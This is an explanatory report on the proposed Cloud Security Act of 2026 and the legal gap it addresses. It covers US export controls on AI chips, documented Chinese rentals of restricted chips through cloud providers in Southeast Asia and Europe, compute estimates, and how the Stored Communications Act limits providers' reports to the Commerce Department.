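# The Cloud Security Act of 2026: the Gottheimer–Moolenaar bill on Chinese access to AI chips through the cloud

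## The bill and the gap it addresses

The Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives about Chinese access to American AI chips through cloud computing, the rental of computers over the internet. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced it on 26 June 2026. The bill would amend the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, to let cloud providers tell the Department of Commerce about suspected misuse of their services by customers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill would not change which rentals are legal.

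The press release from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), also gives 26 June as the date of introduction. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), gives 30 June. It lists Gottheimer as the sponsor and Moolenaar as the only cosponsor. The House sent the six-page bill to its Judiciary Committee.

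Some headlines nonetheless credited Moolenaar. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* first named Gottheimer in its second paragraph. The Select Committee on China, Moolenaar's own committee, put him first in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) and described the two men as co-leading the effort. Axios put Gottheimer first in *Gottheimer and Moolenaar roll out AI cloud security bill* (2026).

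### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a huge number of calculations at once. That makes it well suited to training and running advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). During training, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output improves. Developers of leading models link thousands of chips to do this. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and only a few companies can manufacture them.

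An export control is a legal limit on what people and companies may send out of a country and to whom. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls on chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Export Administration Regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Anyone sending a controlled item to a restricted destination must apply to BIS for a license. Depending on the item and destination, BIS may weigh the application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal.

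The Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not the company's newest, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

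To avoid the presumption of denial, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between the processor and its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, which is under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

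An applicant for case-by-case review must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are exported. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for sales to companies headquartered in China whose facilities are elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia.

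Under the new policy, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the source of these figures, also reports that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

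### Why BIS did not treat rental as an export

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell time on chips in their data centers. The most relevant form of this service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. The customer opens an account, reserves machines, uploads its program and data, and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model, while the chips stay in the provider's data center. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) judges such access more than sufficient for training the most advanced models. Physical possession still matters for some uses, such as autonomous weapons.

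BIS formed its view of these rentals well before they involved restricted AI chips. In October 2008 an inquirer asked how the regulations applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, an older arrangement that spreads work over loosely connected machines. BIS (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, a letter applying the regulations to the facts an inquirer has described. The regulations govern commodities, software and technology. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships or transmits none of these to the user. The provider supplies a service, and the regulations do not cover the service itself.

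Other answers in the letter followed the same reasoning. If a customer sends the results of its computing abroad, the provider does not count as the exporter of those results, because the customer gains the main benefit. The provider also does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because it is not supplying anything that the regulations cover.

The opinion left some duties in place. A provider still exports controlled software or non-public technical instructions when it sends them to a customer. A separate provision restricts what "U.S. persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) may do even when no controlled item moves. They need a license for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS counted cloud services among these services, and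 its regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. But the inquirer had told BIS that a provider cannot see which application its customer is running, and a provider in that position will seldom know enough for the provision to apply.

One answer concerned the remote use of computers that had already left the country. A license exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, whether in person or over a network. BIS kept that bar for individual machines but decided that it did not apply to a cloud, where work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which ones a given user has reached. So in 2009 BIS could already control remote use by attaching terms to hardware exports, but for practical reasons it did not apply this control to clouds.

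Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning from computing capacity to software. The inquirer had described an online store whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS answered that a foreign user of an American server sends in data and receives processed data back. Because the program stays on the server, no software is exported, though technology might be. BIS applied this reasoning even to foreign government users of certain encryption programs, and found no basis for requiring a license.

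Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* said it was tricky to determine when software in the cloud has been exported, and noted that the foreign user works with the program exactly as if it were installed on a local hard drive. Tan says the core rationale for cloud controls on chips is that it is inconsistent to forbid the sale of a chip while permitting remote use of its computing power. Advocates of these controls focus on what the foreign user can do, whereas BIS had considered what crosses the border. The bureau's answer is hard to fault as a reading of regulations about the movement of items, but it fails to keep computing power from a rival, because a model trained on rented chips is no worse than one trained on chips the developer owns.

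*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the regulations as they stood in 2023. It concluded that BIS could reach a cloud service directly only through the restrictions on U.S. persons. BIS arguably had the legal authority to extend those restrictions to advanced chips, but had not used it. Even with an extension, a provider that did not know whom it was serving would rarely have been liable, and providers had no duty to find out where their customers were. CSET therefore expected such controls to be ineffective unless providers were required to identify their customers.

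The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to chips to users in countries that could receive the chips themselves only under license.

### Three cases of rental

What BIS can do about a rental depends on where the data center stands and who runs it.

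When a US provider rents out chips in a data center in the United States, the chips never leave the country. Nvidia's sale to the provider is domestic, and as Tan points out, the same is true if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign parent. BIS therefore has no export license to which it could attach a condition about customers. For example, CSET noted that the controls did not prevent an Alibaba cloud data center in Virginia from buying chips that required a license to ship to Alibaba in China.

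A US provider's data center abroad is different because the chips have to be exported to reach it. If the export requires a license, BIS can set license conditions on who may use the chips, including over a network. The provider is also a U.S. person, but a separately established foreign subsidiary of an American company is not, although the subsidiary's American employees and managers are.

A foreign provider's data center abroad also depends on exported chips, so BIS has the same control over the hardware. It has much less control over the company, because the restrictions on U.S. persons apply only if Americans take part in the sale. Since October 2023, BIS has applied its chip controls based on where a company is headquartered. According to CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, this dealt with the most worrying possibility, Chinese cloud companies building data centers outside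 China. But a Japanese or Indonesian provider does not fall under that test, so it could obtain chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used its power to put conditions on remote access. The January 2026 chip rule was a partial exception. It required Chinese recipients of H200s to screen their own remote users, and license applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The rule applied only to chips bound for China, not to chips in Indonesia or Virginia. The November rule addressed data centers abroad by requiring licenses for chips that will serve Chinese-headquartered companies on a large scale. It was filed on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

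Most known Chinese rentals involve data centers in third countries. Tan found solid evidence of these but much less information about rentals inside the United States, which probably happen too. According to Tan, Chinese companies most likely prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

### The sponsors' argument

Like other advocates of cloud controls, Gottheimer and Moolenaar point out that the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to its adversaries, yet an adversary can rent the same computing power from an American company. Gottheimer complains that China can "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". A cloud company may notice that a customer looks suspicious, but federal privacy law generally forbids it to hand customer content or records to the government, and a company that reports its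 suspicion takes a legal risk. Gottheimer's remedy is to remove that risk, on the argument that companies will then come forward.

Moolenaar focused more on the threat. "China will buy what it can and steal the rest," he said, and he described Chinese efforts to access American data centers and train models there, benefiting China's military and its surveillance of its own people. His committee added that export controls "already prohibit" adversaries from buying advanced AI chips. That claim was too broad by June 2026, because BIS had opened the way to licensed H200 sales five months earlier.

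Gottheimer and Moolenaar both had American providers in mind, and Moolenaar spoke specifically of data centers in the United States. BIS has the fewest tools of its own for those data centers, so a provider's report could be more useful to it there than elsewhere. Public evidence of Chinese use is also scarcest there. The sponsors would presumably say this is because providers cannot safely share what they see. That may be right, but it assumes that providers see a lot, and under the 2009 opinion they had no duty even to ask a customer's nationality.

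The two sponsors described the bill differently on this point. Gottheimer's office spoke of voluntary reports. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, and Ripon Advance also reported that it would impose know-your-customer rules. Moolenaar's and Ripon Advance's descriptions fit an untitled U.S. Congress draft of 11 January 2026, which would have required providers to verify their foreign customers, better than they fit the bill Gottheimer introduced on 30 June.

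## How Chinese companies rent restricted chips

Chinese companies rent restricted chips mostly from non-American providers, in data centers in Southeast Asia and Europe. Journalists and researchers have identified the Chinese customer in at least seven deals. Five were with non-American providers and two with American companies, Oracle and Amazon. Only the two American deals are of a kind the Cloud Security Act could affect, and neither is known to have involved chips inside the United States.

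Renting chips is legally distinct from smuggling them into China in breach of export controls. The US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a defendant who faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. A Chinese company that rented the same chips in Malaysia before November 2026 generally broke no US law. Some companies appear in reports of both renting and smuggling. Alibaba rents chips abroad, and Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that it was also one of several end customers in a suspected scheme to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

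### Rentals from foreign providers

The most recent deals involve Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power and whose backers include Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips at a site in Indonesia. ByteDance has leases in Iceland and Norway. Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba but apparently did not conclude one. The Tencent figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

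Company filings support part of the ByteDance account. While preparing to list in New York, Nscale filed a $105 million loan agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The loan finances 2,304 B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement names a cloud contract with a Singapore company called Spring, as Dina (2026) explains in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. The agreement does not mention ByteDance. The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025 and that the arrangement was legal. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November rule requires Nscale to apply for a US license to continue the arrangement.

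Tan writes that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Tan considers that enough chips to adapt, or fine-tune, an existing advanced model, but far too few to train a new one.

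Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A Singapore data center executive quoted by TechSpot called such arrangements "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and want to comply with the export rules. The New York Times found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. That count does not measure rentals directly, because it includes centers that qualify only through their ownership. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese part-owners or customers, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026).

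In early November 2026, Chinese companies rushed to rent more capacity abroad because they expected Washington to tighten the rules, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). By December, when the November rule was in force, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

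### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. It grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that set up an offshore entity in Singapore with Chinese government backing, according to *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Bloomberg, 2026). Nanos, Nishball and Patel identify Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, part of a review of cloud providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

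Renting chips to Alibaba outside China was permitted at the time, according to Thairath Online, but US officials suspected that Megaspeed had sent some of its chips on to China. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* also raised the possibility that even remote service could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. That would fit BIS's practice of applying chip controls based on where a company is headquartered.

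Suspicion of diversion arose partly because US officials noticed that the volume of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. New York Times reporters who traced Megaspeed's business listings found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they held no Megaspeed hardware. The count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low.

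The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, while Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, a senior executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports this chronology from a joint statement by the two departments. Alice Huang is not related to Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales.

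Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs describes the suspected offenses as false declarations about server purchases. The authorities think servers declared for Malaysia may have gone on elsewhere. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so a conviction there would not establish that Megaspeed had broken American law.

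Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the company stands by this statement and that Nvidia calls the diversion claims "debunked". But the Malaysian ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed and described its visits as routine monitoring, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan Ai Leng, The Business Times, 2026).

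Megaspeed has still lost business. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, replaced it with another tenant in Malaysia, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia then advised data center operators not to host or serve it, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports.

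None of this proves diversion. A blacklisting is an administrative decision, not a court's finding, and in mid-November the two American departments still referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If the report is correct, restricted chips did reach China, but the link to Huang alone does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

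### Rentals from American providers

The most important case involving an American provider is probably the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle rents to ByteDance. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by Aqib Zakaria for the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, treats the cluster's size as the largest uncertainty in its estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent.

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were also offering Chinese customers, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. These offers are weaker evidence that Chinese companies rented the chips than a contract with a named customer would be.

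In a much smaller case, Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project. It went through a middleman, Yunda Technology, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered spending a similar sum with Amazon but did not. Amazon has data centers in many countries, so the chips the university rented could have been in the United States or abroad. Amazon may also have known only the middleman, and so had little to report about the university.

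Five of the seven documented deals involve foreign providers abroad, and one involves an American provider abroad. The Amazon purchase could belong to either American category. This imbalance may partly reflect where reporters have looked. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

### How much computing power China rents

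Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Zakaria estimated rented computing power with a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each uncertain quantity, such as the size of the Johor cluster, a range of plausible values. A program repeatedly drew a value from each range and added them up, which produced a spread of possible totals. He based the ranges for data centers in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia on tender documents and other reports. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. For chips in China itself, he relied mainly on sales data and estimates of smuggling.

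| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

On these figures, rented chips make up over a third of China's total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and add about 56% to the computing power China has at home. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which would lower the 56% to about 51%.

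The estimate of rented power depends heavily on guesswork. Four of the deals described above have published chip counts: Tencent's two, ByteDance's in Norway and INF Tech's. They total about 25,600 chips, or roughly 64,000 H100-equivalents, which is 6% of Zakaria's central estimate. Most of the remainder comes from clusters of uncertain size and from the multiplier. If the Johor cluster is as large as he allows for, American providers, which account for two of the seven deals, could supply much more than two-sevenths of the rented power.

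King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rent all the capacity that anyone could rent. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting capacity set aside for leading American AI developers left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. The lower limit adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. King's and Zakaria's estimates roughly agree, but both rely on press reports, so errors in the reporting would affect both.

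In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads require, and he also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His estimate is a check on the total, but it provides little evidence of how much of that computing power China rents.

Chinese companies seem able to train large models on rented chips when the chips are in a single large cluster. The heaviest traffic during training runs between chips in the same building, while the customer mostly uploads data and downloads the finished model. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay would matter more to a company trying to combine chips in several countries for one training run.

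### Military and commercial use

The known purposes of the rentals are commercial or scientific. INF Tech worked on finance and science, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained general language models. There is no public evidence of military work on the rented chips in any of the seven deals.

The evidence for a military connection is indirect. According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times analysis, Alibaba, which uses data centers in Southeast Asia, co-founded an AI laboratory linked to the Chinese military. Researchers there have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. This connects a company that rents chips with military research, but does not show that the laboratory used rented chips. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, though "state-linked" is much broader than "military".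 *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports demand for the hardware from institutions under US sanctions, but this is not in itself evidence that they rented it.

No military rental has been documented, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to do so. Rented chips are also sufficient for intelligence analysis, and a model trained for commercial purposes can be put to military use later.

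## What cloud providers may tell the government now

The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act are right that an American cloud provider generally may not volunteer a named customer's records to the Commerce Department. The provider's legal risk depends on what it wants to disclose, whether an exception applies, and what a customer could win in court.

The ban comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In 1976, the Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Miller* that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a customer's bank records. Customer records at communications companies seemed equally unprotected, so Congress protected them by statute, according to the Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014).

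### Which providers the Act binds

Section 2702 of title 18 covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets its users send or receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. A company's internal network falls outside the section because it does not serve the public.

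Renting out AI chips closely fits the definition of a remote computing service. In 2024, Commerce proposed that IaaS providers report foreign customers who were training certain large AI models. It defined IaaS as a service that provides processing, storage or other basic computing resources, which is nearly the wording of the 1986 definition of a remote computing service. Salgado and Litt (2024) compared the two definitions in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* and concluded that the Stored Communications Act appeared to forbid the reports Commerce wanted. Salgado had run Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies.

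Groups that often disagree about privacy read the Act the same way. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) objected on behalf of customers, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) objected on behalf of cloud companies and others. The software trade group BSA asked Commerce to revise the reporting duty so that it would not violate the Act. The industry groups also had a commercial reason to resist the rule. According to Salgado and Litt, Commerce's proposal did not mention its conflict with the Act.

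Commerce cannot remove the ban by regulation, because a regulation cannot override a statute. The 2024 proposal relied on an emergency powers law from the 1970s, and Salgado and Litt argued that such a general law gives way to a later, more specific one. That argument would be somewhat weaker against a rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the Stored Communications Act is older than that law, though still more specific.

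A provider might claim that a cluster it built for a single tenant, such as the one Oracle rents to ByteDance in Johor, is not a service "to the public". That claim looks weak if the company also sells cloud computing to anyone who will pay.

### Contents and records

Section 2702, part of the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars a remote computing service from knowingly disclosing the contents it holds for a customer to anyone. The ban on knowingly disclosing "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer applies only to disclosure to a governmental entity, which means a federal, state or local agency in the United States.

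Contents are the substance or meaning of what the customer sends and stores. The ban also covers material that the provider's machines create by processing what the customer sent. In an AI training job, the contents therefore include the training text, the customer's program and the finished model, because the model's internal numbers are computed from uploaded data.

Records from the same job include the customer's name, address and means of payment, the internet addresses it logged in from, the number and type of chips it rented, and how long it ran them. Readings of how heavily the chips are working are probably also records, because they describe the customer's use of the service, even if they reveal that the customer is training a model. A file name could be contents if it conveys what is in the file.

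Most of what a provider could report about a suspicious customer would be records. SIIA told Commerce that a provider can normally see only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, not what the customer's model can do or how it was trained. The ban on giving records to the government therefore matters more for the sponsors' goals than the ban on disclosing contents.

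A California decision has cast doubt on the contents ban but probably matters little here. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, wrote that the ruling upset decades of settled understanding. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the state's Supreme Court to overrule it. A company that only runs a customer's training program has a stronger case than a social network for being covered by the contents ban. The condition about a provider's access to customer data also appears only in that ban, not in the ban on records.

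The ban on disclosing records leaves two gaps. First, it applies only to disclosures to government, so the Act would allow a provider to tell Nvidia that a customer looks like a front company, and Nvidia could then tell BIS. The provider's contract or a foreign privacy law might still forbid this, and a court might see it as evasion if the companies had arranged in advance to pass the information on.

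Providers may also be able to give the government aggregate data. The Department of Justice concluded in its 2014 paper, which does not bind courts, that the Act allows this if the data reveal nothing about any particular customer. Under this reading, a provider may report an unusual surge in traffic across its network, but not the total traffic at an internet address permanently assigned to one customer. The department relied partly on the Act's use of the singular in "a subscriber to or customer of" the service. It acknowledged that Congress wrote explicit exemptions for aggregate data into other privacy laws, so their absence here could be deliberate.

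On the department's reading, a provider could tell BIS what share of its chip capacity in Southeast Asia serves companies headquartered in China, as long as there are enough of these companies that none can be identified. The Act does not explain why the big American providers withheld a similar figure from Zakaria, since he is not a government agency. A tip about one unnamed customer is riskier than an aggregate figure because it still reveals facts about that customer.

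### Foreign customers

The Act protects foreigners as well as Americans, at least when their data are in the United States. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Suzlon Energy Ltd. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2011). Suzlon wanted emails from the Hotmail account of Rajagopalan Sridhar, an Indian citizen in prison abroad, for a civil fraud case in Australia. Microsoft stored the emails on an American server and refused to hand them over.

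The court sided with Microsoft. The law defines a user as "any person or entity" that uses the service with permission, and the court found no reason to exclude foreigners. None of the exceptions in section 2702 mentions citizenship. Suzlon pointed to a Senate report about protecting "our citizens", but the court replied that Congress might have to protect all domestic communications to protect those of Americans. Otherwise an email company would have to work out each account holder's citizenship or residence status before it knew which rules applied.

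*Suzlon* concerned the contents of emails, but its reasoning also applies to records of chip rentals, because the ban on disclosing records likewise protects any "subscriber" or "customer" without mentioning nationality. The decision binds federal courts in California and Washington State, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters.

The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether the Act covers documents stored, or acts committed, outside the United States, citing a 2009 trial court decision, *Zheng v. Yahoo*, which had held that the Act does not cover acts abroad. That leaves the rules for chips rented abroad uncertain. If Oracle's American staff sent BIS a report about a customer in Johor, the data might be in Malaysia, but the disclosure would take place in the United States, so a cautious lawyer would assume that the ban applies.

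### Exceptions that might permit a report

Section 2702 has separate lists of exceptions for contents and for records. CDT and SIIA both told Commerce that no exception covered the reports it proposed to require. But the consent exception may cover voluntary reports.

A provider may disclose records with the customer's lawful consent, and contents with the subscriber's consent. A cloud company could therefore write into its terms of service that it may report suspected export control evasion to BIS, but the wording would have to be explicit. In *Suzlon*, the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument that Sridhar had implicitly consented to disclosure. It noted that his Hotmail agreement promised disclosure only according to US law and in circumstances that did not apply, and that Microsoft had never warned him it might monitor or disclose his messages. The court contrasted this with a customer who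 keeps using a service after learning of a disclosure policy.

An explicit clause is probably the best route open to providers today, but large customers negotiate their contracts and could refuse it, and honest foreign customers might prefer a provider that did not ask for it. Purchases through a middleman, like Shenzhen University's, are also harder to cover because the provider's agreement may be with the middleman alone.

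A provider may also disclose contents or records when this is "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. This exception clearly applies when a customer hacks the provider's systems or pays with stolen cards. It applies much less clearly to a Chinese customer that pays its bills, because the harm is to national security and not to the provider. The provider could argue that the customer broke its terms of service, or that it needs to report the customer to limit its own liability for an export violation. The second argument is stronger, particularly now that the November rule requires licenses for some remote access. A court could still disagree, because the disclosure must be "necessarily" incident to protecting the provider.

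A provider may use the emergency exception if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure without delay. That could cover a customer directing an attack on a hospital's computers, but it could hardly cover a training run whose military value, if any, was months or years away. CDT took the same view of disclosures about the foreign AI customers in Commerce's proposal. Salgado and Litt observe that Congress could have added an exception for emergencies declared by the president but did not.

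A narrower exception lets a provider give a law enforcement agency contents that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. The provider cannot search for such evidence, and until November 2026 most rentals to Chinese companies were not crimes. The list of exceptions for customer records has no equivalent, so a provider that accidentally finds a criminal plan in a customer's files may pass on the plan but cannot use this exception to disclose the customer's billing history.

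### Sharing under the cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides other laws, including the Stored Communications Act, for certain reports about cyberattacks. It protects companies from liability when they follow its procedures. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) describes the cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies may share. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat such as malicious scanning, a security weakness or a way of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping such threats.

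A provider could use the 2015 law to report a customer that broke into other accounts to obtain computing time or launched attacks from rented machines. But an ordinary rental doesn't threaten anyone's computers, even if the renter has ties to the Chinese military, so the law covers few of the reports that Gottheimer and Moolenaar want.

The law is also an unreliable basis for a long-term reporting program. Congress enacted it for ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that these short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the law.

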